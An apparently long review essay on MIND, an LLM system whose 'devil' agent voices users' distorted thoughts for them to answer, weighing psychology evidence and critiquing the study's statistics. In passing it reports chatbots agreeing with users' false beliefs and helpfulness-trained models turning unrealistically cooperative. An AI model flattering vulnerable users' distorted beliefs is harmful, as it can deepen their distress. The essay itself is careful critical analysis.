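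In *The externalization of internal experiences in psychotherapy through generative artificial intelligence* (Haber, Hadar Shoval and colleagues, 2025), a language model played a volunteer's inner critic with a psychologist present. The volunteer, Meir, was a 32-year-old educator who thought he was bad at his job. He imagined his critic as a cynical, highly educated old man named Amos. At first the model made Amos too encouraging, and he kept telling Meir that he had potential. Meir complained in brackets, which the program treated as an instruction. Amos then told him that he lacked the abilities a teacher needs, and Meir replied, "It feels to me that you are speaking the truth."

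At this point Meir was losing. The psychologist asked where he knew Amos from, and Meir thought of his father. The psychologist then had the program add Mira, a kind older woman Meir had invented in the previous session, and suggested to Amos that this concern for truth might be a way to avoid emotion. By the end, Meir felt some empathy for Amos. He called the experience very profound but sometimes too exposing, and said he wouldn't want to use such a program without his therapist. He also felt that Amos had manipulated Mira into being more loyal to Amos than to him.

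This was one volunteer in two simulated sessions, and the psychologist was the study's first author. Still, it shows how much a therapist may have to do when a user starts to agree with the voice. MIND's guide gives advice in every round, whether or not the user is in trouble, and the user can't hand the comforter's part to someone else and watch.

### Distance from the thought

The first reason these methods might help is self-distancing, or looking at one's own experience as an outsider would. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, asked people in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's situation, for instance by admitting what they didn't know. The difference disappeared when they took an outsider's view of their own case. The study measured how well people reasoned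 about an imagined event, and it did not involve patients or distorted beliefs.

Self-distancing requires the user to see the worry as somebody else's for a while. MIND helps with this in one respect, because its character has a different name and life from the user's. People who spoke as their own self-critic in *'From a place of vulnerability'* reported that physically leaving the critic's chair helped them separate from the critic, and a fictional lawyer on a screen may help in the same way.

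But Chen and colleagues also want the devil to match the user's inner voice as closely as possible, and the closer the match, the less distance the user has from it. Shirvani, whose self-clone chatbots copied their users' supportive side, concluded that such a persona should be familiar but deliberately different from the user in some ways. She also cautions that talking to oneself can create distance or amplify negative emotions, depending on the context and the person's state of mind.

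### Practising the answer

A person may have a good answer to a distorted thought but fail to remember it when the thought occurs. Brewin (2006), in *Understanding Cognitive Behaviour Therapy*, argues that therapy leaves negative memories in place but makes more helpful ones easier to retrieve, so that the person recalls those instead when something brings the problem to mind. If so, it makes sense to practise retrieving the answer in response to the thought itself.

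Berwian and colleagues suggest another benefit of rehearsal. A client may accept that their boss won't fire them for a mistake and still be too frightened to report it, because their automatic reaction hasn't changed along with their explicit belief. Imagining the conversation with the new belief in mind might gradually train the reaction too. Without that training, the old reaction may return under stress. They base this hypothesis on models of learning and say it needs testing before therapists act on it. A vivid scene in which someone voices the old fear would be a reasonable way to test it.

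For this to work, the user has to produce the answer from memory, the thought has to resemble the one that will come up later, and the answer has to fit the user's own life, not just the character's. The devil can supply a realistic thought when its lines match the user's own thinking. But a user who copies the guide's advice isn't recalling anything. MIND could avoid this by hiding the advice until the user has made a first attempt.

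### Persuading oneself

People often find their own arguments more convincing than other people's. Janis and King (1954), in *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change*, had students give a talk in favour of a view they had not held, while others listened. The speakers generally moved further towards the view than the listeners did. Mazzucato, Savastano and Iudici (2026), in *Role-playing interventions in adult psychotherapy*, cite early studies in which acting something out changed attitudes and behaviour more than discussing it.

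MIND has an advantage over chairwork because its users argue only for the kinder view, while the devil agent voices the despair. Chairwork patients spend part of the session arguing for their inner critic, which could do harm if arguing for a position makes it more convincing.

The advantage depends on whether users come up with the arguments themselves. Someone who rewords the guide's suggestion is more like the students who listened. This may be why Burns makes patients defend their kind words under cross-examination, and why therapists mostly ask questions in cognitive restructuring.

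### Inoculation

The American psychologist William McGuire proposed in the early 1960s that people could be protected against persuasion much as they are protected against disease by a vaccine. He worked with beliefs that hardly anyone had heard challenged, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. A strong attack could easily shake these beliefs because people had never needed to defend them. In an experiment by McGuire and Papageorgis (1961), people who had first seen weak attacks and replies to them resisted a later strong attack better than people who had seen only arguments for the belief.

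In MIND's case, the devil's speech is the weakened attack, the user's reply is the defence, and the strong attack comes later, on some bad night. The first condition is that the devil's attack is weak, but the devil isn't instructed to keep it weak, and in the exam-failure case it made the worry worse.

A bigger problem with the analogy is that McGuire's participants already held the belief he wanted to protect. A user who is 80 per cent convinced they are a failure has no healthy belief to defend yet, so they are more like a patient who already has the disease.

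Burns's advice on relapse fits the theory much better. He recommends externalisation of voices for patients who have just recovered, so that they can practise answering the thoughts that a relapse will probably bring. A patient might think, for example, that the therapy didn't work and he is a hopeless case after all. He might prepare the answer that he had a fight with his wife last night, so it is no surprise that he feels upset. Inoculation is therefore a reason to offer something like MIND to people who are well and want to stay well. It is a much weaker reason to offer it to people in the middle of a bad spell.

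### What software could add

All the human versions require a trained person who is willing to play an unpleasant role. Chen and colleagues point out that face-to-face therapy takes a lot of time and money, which limits how many people can get it. Practice depends on repetition, and a program can repeat the same scene ten times at night. It can also write a new scene for each worry, whereas the virtual-reality exercises that inspired MIND had fixed scenes and scripts.

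Privacy might matter even more to some users. Shahar reports that only about a third of people with social anxiety disorder have had treatment specifically for it. Many people with the disorder fear that a therapist, too, will find them inadequate, and typing to a program might be easier. But Shahar regards a therapist's acceptance as part of the treatment, and a program that nobody else sees can't offer that. The privacy is also incomplete. Haber and colleagues' program opened with a warning that users' data were not secure and that the company might use the data for training.

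When a listener asked whether people could do externalisation of voices alone, Burns said in Feeling Good (2024) that he had no data. He suggested that people record their negative thoughts in the second person and answer them on playback, but said they nearly always need an experienced partner who can swap roles and show them how to win. He added that the chatbot in his own app, Feeling Great, could now do this.

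Feeling Good's *What's the Latest on The Feeling Great App?* reports that seven negative feelings fell by more than 60 per cent within 90 minutes for most new users. These figures come from the app's makers, who sell it and mention no comparison group, and the chatbot uses many methods besides this one. The figures are therefore little evidence of the value of answering a negative voice, and none about the effects of a devil that never swaps roles.

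### The objection about empty reassurance

In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, a lawyer calls himself a loser and gets the reply "Don't worry. You're great!" One could object that this reply is worthless, since it contains no evidence and the lawyer has surely heard it before. Anxious people often ask for reassurance, feel better briefly and then ask again, so a program that trains them to give reassurance may teach them a bad habit.

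Supporters can answer that comfort doesn't have to be empty. In another of the illustrations, a doctor overhears his boss say that he isn't the best and decides that his career is a mess. The user replies that "not being the best doesn't mean you're not great" and suggests asking the boss for advice. This reply addresses the doctor's error, the jump from "not the best" to "a mess", and gives him a way to find out more. MIND's guide is supposed to steer users towards such replies.

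A user can also respond with compassion to a fear that is realistic. If an employee's branch is closing, a friend can't honestly say that everything will be fine, but they can say that losing a job is hard and that it doesn't make anyone worthless. A user who learns to say this to a character, and then to themselves, has a response that stays true even if the feared event happens.

A user may write such a reply without believing it. Burns asks his patients directly whether they believe theirs. In a demonstration for his app, one of its developers rated his belief in a worrying thought at 80 per cent before the exercise and 20 per cent after it. He was content to stop there because he thought some of the worry was realistic. MIND could ask users for the same two ratings of their own worry, not the character's, which would give a user who had written "you're great" without meaning it a chance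 to say so.

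## The case that voicing distorted thoughts strengthens them

Someone who types "you're great" to the character without meaning it has still read the character's speech, and will have read several more by the end of the session. The case against devil agents is about what that reading does to the user. It runs as follows:

1. Hearing or rehearsing a negative interpretation makes it come to mind more easily and seem more believable.
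2. This is more likely when the voice is fluent, speaks in the first person and talks about the listener's own troubles.
3. Some users can't give the voice a convincing answer, especially vulnerable users, whose present condition or history makes harm more likely.
4. Some users therefore finish a session believing the thought more strongly than when they began.

The conclusion concerns only some users, so it could be true even if MIND helped most people. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, none involving chatbots, on whether hearing or rehearsing a thought strengthens it.

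### Reading gloomy sentences

In 1968 Emmett Velten had people read 60 sentences aloud to see whether the words would change their mood. He wanted evidence for a type of cognitive therapy that teaches patients how their own interpretations affect their feelings, according to *Gradual positive and negative affect induction* (Out, Goudbeek and Krahmer, 2020). Some people read a cheerful series and others a depressing one, both beginning with "Today is neither better nor worse than any other day". The depressing series grew steadily more negative, and its last sentence expressed a wish to go to sleep and never wake up. Afterwards, people who had read it chose more depressed words to describe themselves and talked less than those who had read the cheerful series.

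Velten's sentences closely resemble a devil agent's speech, and other researchers have often replicated his result. *Phenomenological Characteristics of Autobiographical Memories*, a study that used the same 60 sentences, cites a pooled effect of r = 0.52 for negative mood induction, which is large for psychology.

The evidence that the sentences themselves cause the change is less clear. Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues (2019), in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, randomly assigned 445 people to different eight-minute procedures, each a film clip followed by music. During the music, some people read sentences such as "I feel worthless", while others closed their eyes and tried to enter the mood. The negative procedures raised sadness by 1.28 standard deviations compared with neutral ones, but reading the sentences worked no better than the closed-eyes method.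 An earlier comparison with 15 people per condition also found no difference. In both studies people knew which mood to aim for, so some may have reported the sadness they thought the researchers wanted.

Out and colleagues found something similar with pictures. Their participants saw 40 increasingly unpleasant pictures and either described them aloud or looked at them in silence. Describing negative pictures made people feel worse, but no worse than looking at them silently did.

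These changes in mood may also pass quickly. Out and colleagues cite an analysis of about 74,000 Twitter users in which negative emotion faded with a half-life of five minutes after people put it into words. They also cite research on expressive writing, in which people write about a traumatic event for 15 to 20 minutes on several days. The writers usually feel worse right afterwards but better in the long run.

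The main weakness of this research as evidence against MIND is that it measures mood rather than belief. Someone who reads "I feel worthless" and becomes sad may not believe it any more than before. Velten also told people to try to feel what each sentence suggested, whereas MIND asks its users to answer back.

The choice of sentences does count against MIND, however. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues left out "There is no hope" and "I'm completely alone" as too despairing, but nothing in the devil's prompt rules out lines like these.

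### Training people to expect the worst

Interpretation-bias training is more relevant, because it is designed to change how people interpret events and researchers then test whether it has. *How to Boost Positive Interpretations?* (Menne-Lothmann, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical exercise. Participants read a story in which they have just painted their lounge, and the friends they have invited to dinner look surprised as they walk in. The story describes the friends' reaction as one of "pl–sure" or "h–rr–r", depending on the participant's group, and the participant fills in the missing letters. Participants may then answer a question about whether their friends liked the room, and in the negative version the correct answer is no. After many such stories, the researchers present new ambiguous ones to see how participants interpret them.

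*Induced emotional interpretation bias and anxiety* (Mathews and Mackintosh, 2000) reports five experiments of this kind, with 10 to 14 people in each group. Negative training made people interpret new information as more threatening, and positive training made them interpret it as less threatening. Their interpretations shifted even when they had not worked out the meanings themselves, but their anxiety changed only when they had.

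MIND's users read the devil's interpretations without having to produce them. If this finding carries over, they might start to see events more negatively without feeling more anxious, and a mood questionnaire would not detect the change. But users have to produce the kinder interpretation themselves, unless they copy it from the guide, so they practice the helpful interpretation in the more powerful way.

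Later studies gave weaker results. Menne-Lothmann and colleagues pooled 42 articles covering 2,526 adults. Each figure in the table is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and a minus sign means a change for the worse.

| Outcome | Negative training | Positive or benign training |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, before and after training | −0.20 (25 groups) | +0.25 (47 groups) |
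| Choice of positive interpretations, before and after training | −0.22, not statistically significant (5 groups) | +0.43 (20 groups) |
| Mood, before and after a stressful task | −0.80 (10 groups) | −0.79 (18 groups) |

A change of −0.20 means that about 58 per cent of people felt worse after negative training, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The evidence on interpretation is mixed. With only five groups measured both before and after negative training, the pooled change could easily be zero. A comparison made only after training is more worrying, because people given negative training showed no preference between positive and negative meanings, whereas those given neutral training still preferred positive ones.

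The last row of the table is about resilience. *The causal role of interpretive bias in anxiety reactivity* (2006) reports that training altered how 48 students reacted to a stressful video. Across all the studies, however, the type of training made little difference to how badly people reacted to stress.

Nearly all the people who received negative training were healthy, probably because it would be hard to justify giving it to patients. As a result, there is less evidence about patients, the users critics worry about most.

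### One "what if?" after another

Therapists use decatastrophising to help clients move away from the worst case. Vasey and Borkovec (1992), in *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts*, adapted it into an interview that does nearly the opposite. The person names a worry, then something bad that could come of it, then something bad that could come of that, and so on. Someone who starts with a missed deadline might go on to a bad reference, a year without work and the loss of their flat.

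Chronic worriers came up with more steps than other people and, unlike them, became more uncomfortable as they went along. The catastrophes were mostly the same in both groups, but the worriers thought them more likely to happen. Vasey and Borkovec argue that frequent repetition has given worriers a large store of answers to "what if?" questions.

That explanation would support the case against MIND, but the study can't confirm it. The study compared worriers with other people, and the worriers may have gone over these disasters so often because they already believed in them. *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire* adds that the interviewer knows who has been diagnosed with a disorder, and that asking for steps may lead people to produce more of them than they otherwise would.

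Davey and Levy, in *Catastrophic worrying*, used similar interviews in six studies. Worriers were more willing than other people to catastrophise about a new, hypothetical worry, and even about something good in their lives. They were also more likely to connect the new worry to ones they already had, and they tended to bring up their own inadequacy whatever the topic.

This is a reason to be careful about giving worriers new things to worry about. A user who complains about grades and then reads about not graduating may well adopt the second fear and take it as more proof of being useless. Text might also be a poor medium for these users. *Verbal worry facilitates attention to threat in high-worriers* reports an experiment where people who worry a lot practised worrying either in words or in mental images. Worrying in words increased their attention to threat.

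Unlike a catastrophising interview, though, MIND follows each of the devil's speeches with the guide's suggestion for challenging it, such as asking how likely the feared event is. Users therefore get both catastrophising and decatastrophising in every round, and we can't tell from the interview studies which has the greater effect.

Friends can also get stuck going over a problem and the feelings it causes without moving towards a solution, which psychologists call co-rumination. One friend describes a fear and the other sympathises, which encourages the first to describe another. A MIND user who only comforts the devil could fall into the same pattern. The guide's emphasis on concrete actions should help to prevent this, but only if the user follows its advice.

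### Repetition and belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have come across it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments, in which people judged statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later they judged some of the same statements again, mixed with new ones, and rated the repeated ones as more valid, so the effect can last much longer than a sad mood.

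The illusory truth effect is also well established. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated a small effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer with more repetitions.

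The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Disagreeing with a statement may not prevent this effect. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports it in people who disagreed with the claims. A user could therefore reject a distorted thought the agent voices and still find it slightly more believable the next time.

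Most of these statements were trivia, news headlines or marketing claims, which are very different from "I'm useless". *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (Szpunar, Jing and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier study of more personal material, in which repeatedly imagining negative future experiences made them seem more plausible.

Ye and colleagues also describe conditions that weaken the effect, and several of them apply to MIND:

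- Repetition doesn't reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements. A contented person may find "I'm a failure" too silly to be affected by hearing it again, while a depressed person finds it quite plausible. If so, repetition would affect the people who can least afford it.
- It also has no reliable effect on headlines written as questions, and anxious thoughts are often questions.
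- The effect shrinks when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. MIND could ask users to do this before showing them the guide's advice.
- Labelling a statement "false" got rid of the effect in one study, but labelling it "disputed" did little. The guide's advice is a label of a sort. "This is all-or-nothing thinking" is close to "false", whereas a suggestion to look at the evidence is closer to "disputed".

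The repeated statements also have to mean the same thing, so the difference between MIND's two sets of prompts matters. One set requires the devil to show some distortion in every speech, so it may keep rewording "I'm useless". The other requires it to improve every round, which makes such repetition less likely, and its users would hear the thought in its worst form only once or twice.

### A voice like the user's own

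There is much less evidence that a personal, fluent voice makes these effects worse. Velten's depressing sentences were the same for every reader, and none of the experiments above compared a voice written for one listener with a general one.

Some of the findings do support this. Menne-Lothmann and colleagues examined what made benign training more effective and found that mood improved only in groups told to imagine the situations happening to themselves. They did not run this analysis for negative training, but imagining oneself in the situations would probably strengthen its effects too.

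Language models have been good at writing distorted thoughts for years. Maddela, Ung and colleagues (2023), in *Training Models to Generate, Recognize, and Reframe Unhelpful Thoughts*, gave models short descriptions of invented people and asked for a thought containing a particular distortion. Judges rated 100 of the results. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, did better than human writers at both fluency and including the right distortion.

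Given a description of someone who loves eating out with their family, a smaller model wrote that one day they would all get food poisoning and die. GPT-3.5 wrote that the person had run out of money for these meals and that "maybe they won't want to hang out with me anymore". Most people could dismiss the first thought, but a lonely person might believe the second. Since repetition does little to make wildly implausible claims more believable, a more capable model may be more dangerous when it voices a user's distorted thoughts.

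However, an agent may not need to copy a user's thoughts closely to cause harm. The worriers in Davey and Levy's studies connected an unfamiliar worry to their own lives without help. A close copy also might not cause harm, because a user may be able to argue more effectively with a thought they recognise.

### When the user has no answer

Velten's readers had no chance to object to the sentences, and people in negative interpretation training had to agree with the gloomy ending to get the answer right. MIND's users can reply, so supporters can fairly say that the laboratory results are a poor guide to its effects, but only for users who can come up with a reply they believe.

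Therapists expect many patients to struggle with this. Meir, the educator who argued with a simulated inner critic, eventually told it that it was speaking the truth, even though a psychologist was with him. A depressed user who is alone may well do the same. The session would then be closer to Velten's procedure than to therapy, because the user would be reading despairing sentences and agreeing with them.

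Patients don't seem to be especially sensitive to repetition itself. Ye and colleagues note that the illusory truth effect appears in both clinical and non-clinical groups. The greater danger for vulnerable users probably lies in how they respond to the distorted thought. Szpunar and colleagues cite research in which patients with anxiety disorders found negative future events more vivid and more likely than other people did. A user like that has to answer an agent they already think is partly right.

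### The reply that users think this already

Supporters can argue that the devil tells users nothing new. Someone who thinks "I'm useless" twenty times a day will hardly be harmed by reading it once more, and this time somebody is helping them answer it. Vasey and Borkovec's results give this some support, since worriers and other people imagined much the same catastrophes. It seems many people have such thoughts and most don't take them very seriously.

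However, those results also show that having a thought is different from believing it. The worriers stood out because they thought the catastrophes were likely. An agent could harm a user without introducing any new thoughts, by making the existing ones more convincing.

Voicing a user's distorted thoughts could strengthen them by giving the user better arguments for them. "I'm useless" is often little more than a feeling, and the person may find little support for it when they look for reasons. The devil agent is prompted to supply reasons. In the exam-failure case, the user reminded the student of a good result, and in a later round the student said that it didn't mean anything. A user who reads this has learned how to dismiss good results, including their own. A therapist playing the negative voice might use the same argument, but can then swap roles and show the patient how to answer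 it.

The agent can also introduce new thoughts, as it did with the fear of not graduating. Even a familiar thought might be more convincing when the agent says it. People who have only called themselves useless in private could take the devil's speech as independent confirmation, although the program was only instructed to sound like them.

### Warnings from people who build these systems

Maddela and colleagues released about 10,000 distorted thoughts and about 27,000 helpful rewordings of them as practice material for people learning CBT techniques. They warn that using the material without a trained professional could be harmful, because nobody had tested it on people while watching for problems such as increased anxiety.

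Maddela and colleagues also warn of a "warped understanding" of which thoughts are unhelpful. Their own results show how this might happen. When they asked GPT-3.5 to name the distortion in a text, it had trouble recognising texts that contained none, and it changed 40 per cent of its answers when they reordered the examples in its prompt. Newer models may be much more reliable, but a learner who trusted a program with these faults could come to see ordinary worries as errors. They were warning about untested material and had not found any harm. The thoughts in their material also belonged to invented people, so a learner would usually be reading about somebody else's troubles.

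Chen and colleagues accept that the devil may amplify a user's distortions, but they treat this as a stage that the guide will correct. They describe the user as starting out as a passive recipient of distorted thoughts and becoming an active participant with the guide's help. They also tried a version of the strategist's prompt that stops the story if the scenes seem to be reinforcing the user's distortions.

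None of the studies behind this argument measured how strongly people believed a thought about themselves before and after an agent voiced it. The case against MIND is therefore an inference from experiments on sad moods, ambiguous stories and trivia. Those experiments give good reasons to look for reinforcement, but we can't infer from them how often it happens.

### Where the two cases disagree

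Supporters and critics could agree on all the experiments above and still disagree about MIND, because they expect different answers to four questions.

Supporters expect users to be less convinced of their distorted thought some days after a session, while critics expect some users to be more convinced. Chen and colleagues used PANAS, a 20-item questionnaire on current mood that has no questions about belief.

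The best precedents for MIND all involve a therapist. Software could provide much of the same benefit if patients benefit mainly from arguing with the voice, but very little if they benefit mainly from what the therapist does around the argument.

Supporters assume that the devil's arguments can be refuted and that the guide will be sensible. The exam-failure case gives some reason to doubt this. A chatbot may also start to agree with a user's false beliefs, which would be especially harmful if it had just voiced them.

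MIND might not detect harm in time because it has only the user's comforting words to go on, while a therapist can see a patient go quiet or start to cry.

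## What the tests of MIND show

In the published tests of MIND, only two people used it for a worry of their own. Most of the other evidence is professionals' ratings of what the program wrote.

| Test | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 5 mental-health professionals | Ten rounds of conversation with each of seven models |
| Comparison with other methods | 7 professionals | MIND, counselling, a chatbot and empathy training |
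| Topics | Evaluators with expertise in therapy | Five examples for each of seven kinds of worry |
| Reduced versions | 4 clinical psychology researchers | Three examples from each version |
| Comparison of characters | Not stated | Five characters for the user to comfort |
| Student experiment | 8 students | Their own mood; six also rated the program they used |

### Choosing the devil's model

Chen and colleagues wanted the devil to match the user's inner voice closely, so they first tested how well seven models could play a patient with distorted thinking. Five professionals talked to the models and scored them from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, 4.44, so they used it in the main tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.24, and the other five averaged below 4.

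GPT-4o was slightly better at speaking fluently and identifying the type of distortion. Gemini won because it scored higher for personalisation (4.6 to 3.6) and for emotional expression (4.4 to 4.0), which measured how well it conveyed feelings such as helplessness and hopelessness. These strengths also make Gemini the riskier choice if the critics are right about fluent, personal voices.

For another criterion, "dialogue stability", raters judged whether a model showed distorted thinking in every round or sometimes lapsed into ordinary thinking. The distortion could vary in degree, so a character who became a little less sure of being a failure could still score well, but one who recovered would lose marks. This makes sense for a simulated patient who has to last a whole training session, but less sense for the devil, whose distortions are supposed to weaken as the user comforts it.

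A single stability score also can't distinguish a believable recovery from a model slipping out of its role. *MASC* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to keep simulated clients in character, warns that models trained to be helpful may become unrealistically cooperative and announce plans to change too early. Its benchmark therefore scores a client's lasting traits separately from emotions and readiness to change, since a model can get every background fact right and still recover too fast. *MASC* cites MIND but does not test it. The same tendency to cooperate is another possible explanation for a devil that calms down after a few kind words.

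The five professionals judged how a typical patient sounds. Nobody asked users whether the devil sounded like them.

### The 13 per cent improvement

The seven professionals in the main comparison were a psychiatrist, two psychotherapists, two rehabilitation therapists and two nurses. They compared MIND with counselling by a licensed therapist, a chatbot acting as a therapist, and a text imitation of the virtual-reality exercises that inspired MIND. They rated each from 1 to 5 for immersion, coherence, engagement, emotional relief, satisfaction and interest.

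MIND equalled or beat the alternatives on every scale and scored a perfect 5 for satisfaction and interest. Chen and colleagues report that its engagement score was 17.1 per cent higher than counselling's, and that its average improvement across the six scales was 13 per cent. They don't explain how they calculated the average.

On a 1-to-5 scale like this, 13 per cent is roughly half a point, such as a rise from 4 to 4.5 (12.5 per cent). If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the same opinions would produce a rise from 3 to 3.5, or about 17 per cent. The figure can mean that seven professionals liked MIND somewhat more than the alternatives, but not that symptoms fell by 13 per cent or that 13 more people in every hundred recovered, because the test measured neither. Even the score for emotional relief was a professional's judgement of how well the method would calm someone.

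The scales also suit MIND better than they suit counselling. The definition of immersion refers to a game's narrative, coherence includes the plot, engagement is the interaction between player and game, and interest is the appeal of interactive fiction. A counselling session has no plot, and a useful one may be dull or uncomfortable. The raters could easily tell which method was MIND, so any enthusiasm for a new idea could have affected their scores.

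Scores were lower than the earlier perfect ones when evaluators rated 35 examples of MIND on different topics, averaging 3.86 for satisfaction and 3.54 for interest on the same scales. Work problems, like the lawyer's, had the lowest score for emotional relief, at 3.25.

It is also unclear which version of MIND the seven professionals rated. Chen and colleagues write in their February 2025 preprint that they had evaluated the system only in Chinese, and in the November version that the main results come from experiments in English. Yet the scores for the seven models and the 17.1 per cent lead over counselling are the same in both. Only the English prompts require the devil's thoughts to improve every round, so the professionals may have rated either a character who reliably recovers or one who always stays somewhat distorted.

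### The student experiment

The student experiment is the only published test in which people used MIND for their own worries. Chen and colleagues recruited eight university students aged 18 to 21, each with a worry that had bothered them for between a day and a week. They excluded anyone with a current mental illness or at risk of self-harm or suicide. Six students were randomly assigned, two to each program, to MIND, EmoLLM (a language model for understanding emotions) or CACTUS (a counselling chatbot based on CBT). These six students each exchanged five rounds of text with their program in a counselling room. The other two students were the control group and used no program.

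All eight completed the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) before and after. Controls filled it in twice, 30 minutes apart. The questionnaire lists ten positive feelings, such as interested, strong and proud, and ten negative ones, such as guilty, scared and ashamed. People rate each from 1 to 5, so the total for either kind ranges from 10 to 50.

The main text reports that positive feelings rose by an average of 1.46 points with MIND and negative feelings fell by 0.65. The appendix prints every student's answers, and these give different averages. The two MIND users' positive scores rose by 25 and 24 points in total. Dividing the sum, 49, by the 20 individual ratings gives an average rise of 2.45. The same calculation for the other groups produces this table:

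| Group | Positive feelings, reported | Positive feelings, recalculated | Negative feelings, reported | Negative feelings, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | +1.46 | +2.45 | −0.65 | −2.50 |
| CACTUS | +1.35 | +2.25 | −0.52 | −2.10 |
| EmoLLM | +0.36 | +0.70 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Control group | −0.11 | −0.20 | +0.03 | +0.10 |

Chen and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. The reported change for MIND is 60 per cent of the recalculated one for positive feelings but only 26 per cent for negative feelings, so a single scaling factor can't account for it. The order of the groups is the same with either set of figures, but the size of the effect is uncertain until someone resolves the mismatch.

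If the individual answers are correct, the changes were very large. One MIND user's total for negative feelings fell from 40 to 14 and the other's from 37 to 13, where the lowest possible total is 10. Politeness may explain some of the change. A researcher had explained the questionnaire and the rating criteria beforehand, and a team member was present throughout, so the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But the EmoLLM users were in the same position and reported much smaller changes, so politeness probably doesn't explain all of it.

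The comparison with CACTUS is a better test of the devil's effect, because CACTUS offers CBT-style counselling without one. Its users improved nearly as much as MIND's, and one of them gained 25 points in positive feelings, the same as the better of the two MIND users. Negative feelings fell more for both MIND users than for either CACTUS user, but with two people in each group, that would happen by chance one time in six even if the programs were equally good. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a distorted voice adds anything to an ordinary CBT chatbot.

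The test gives some reassurance about immediate distress. Neither MIND user rated any negative feeling higher afterwards or any positive feeling lower. One commented that consoling others can be a way of giving oneself a positive suggestion, which is the effect the designers hoped for. But if one user in ten reacted badly to the devil, a test with two users would have an 81 per cent chance of including no one who did. The exclusions were ethically right, but they also removed the people critics worry about most.

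The six students who used a program also rated it on six scales. MIND averaged 5 for immersion, emotional relief and satisfaction, and 4.5 for the other three. Chen and colleagues write that it outperformed the other programs on all six scales, but their table shows it tied with CACTUS on coherence. Each score is the average of two students' ratings, so a half-point lead amounts to one extra point from one student.

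### Removing parts of MIND

Chen and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes one part of a system at a time to find out how much each contributes. They report that performance dropped by an average of 42 per cent in versions of MIND without the guide, the strategist or the memory. Versions that relied only on the guide or only on the devil also scored lower than the full program.

A figure caption lists the devil among the agents tested, but neither the text nor the printed prompts describe a version that removes only the devil. The guide-only version comes closest, but it also lacks the strategist's developing story, so its lower scores might have nothing to do with the missing devil.

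The raters were also judging the quality of the writing. Unsurprisingly, a serial story becomes less coherent when the program keeps no record of earlier episodes, but this is little evidence of whether the program helps anyone. In the version without the guide, the printed prompt has a language model playing the user, so that test doesn't show whether users can answer the devil unaided.

A version without the devil would be easy to build. The trigger could describe the lawyer sitting at his desk and worrying about the case, and the user could comfort him without reading his thoughts. Comparing how much users benefit from each version would give direct evidence of whether reading the thoughts matters. If users benefited just as much without them, the devil's speeches would be an unnecessary risk.

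A second comparison could test the devil against a character who resembles the user but challenges distorted thoughts instead of voicing them. Shirvani and colleagues showed prospective users a concept for such a character in interviews, a self-clone that challenges the user's self-critical account of an everyday event and suggests less harmful interpretations. The comparison would help to show whether users gain more from answering a distorted thought or from hearing someone like themselves answer it.

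### Comforting a mirror image

The appendix also compares five characters a user might comfort in the text imitation of empathy training, not in MIND itself. The user comforts a crying little girl who has the same worry, then takes her place to review the comforting words. The girl never speaks. The model describes only her behaviour and visible emotions, and its prompt requires that she stop crying by the tenth round.

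Chen and colleagues replaced her with other characters, including the user's own mirror image. These are some of the average ratings:

| Character | Immersion | Emotional relief | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's mirror image | 4.50 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Little girl | 4.00 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| Little boy | 3.75 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Woman | 3.25 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Man | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.75 |

The MIND paper concludes that the choice of character doesn't matter much because the scores vary little. Yet the mirror image scored 1.25 points higher than the man for both immersion and relief, while MIND's 13 per cent improvement reflects a difference of only about half a point. It is hard to tell whether the gap between the characters is more than chance without knowing how many people rated them.

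Supporters could take the result as evidence that people find it more absorbing and soothing to comfort a figure who resembles them, which is the idea behind the devil as an "alternate self". The result also fits the engagement Shirvani found with self-clones, although the clones spoke as a supportive future self.

The mirror image scored well for relief without voicing any distorted thoughts, so critics could argue that the benefit may come from the resemblance and the act of comforting. They could also argue that greater immersion makes the devil more dangerous, since a user absorbed in a scene with a lookalike may find it harder to dismiss what the lookalike says. The ratings can't settle this, because none of the characters spoke.

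### What the tests did not measure

None of the tests measured how strongly users believed their distorted thoughts, so they can't show whether MIND strengthens or weakens that belief. Chen and colleagues write that MIND develops self-compassion, but they didn't give the students a questionnaire about it.

Chen and colleagues also did not follow up with the students after the session. A student who felt better in the counselling room might have lain awake that night repeating one of the devil's lines, and the study would not have detected it. They do not report whether there were adverse events, such as a student becoming upset partway through or needing help afterwards. Two short questionnaires, one the next day and one a week later, could have covered most of this.

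The paper presents MIND as an initial attempt. It calls for clinical trials with patients and for licensed professionals to supervise any use of the system.

### Newer systems

No replication of MIND seems to have appeared by December 2026. The survey *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026) describes MIND's four agents and memory but adds no evidence that the method works.

The closest successor is *CyberSelf* (2026), a virtual-reality system in which users talk to a double with their face and a clone of their voice. The double describes the user's problem or voices the user's self-criticism, and the user advises or comforts it. Before starting, users describe themselves, their situation and how the double should speak, so the program has far more information than MIND gets from a single worry. CyberSelf has no guide to suggest replies.

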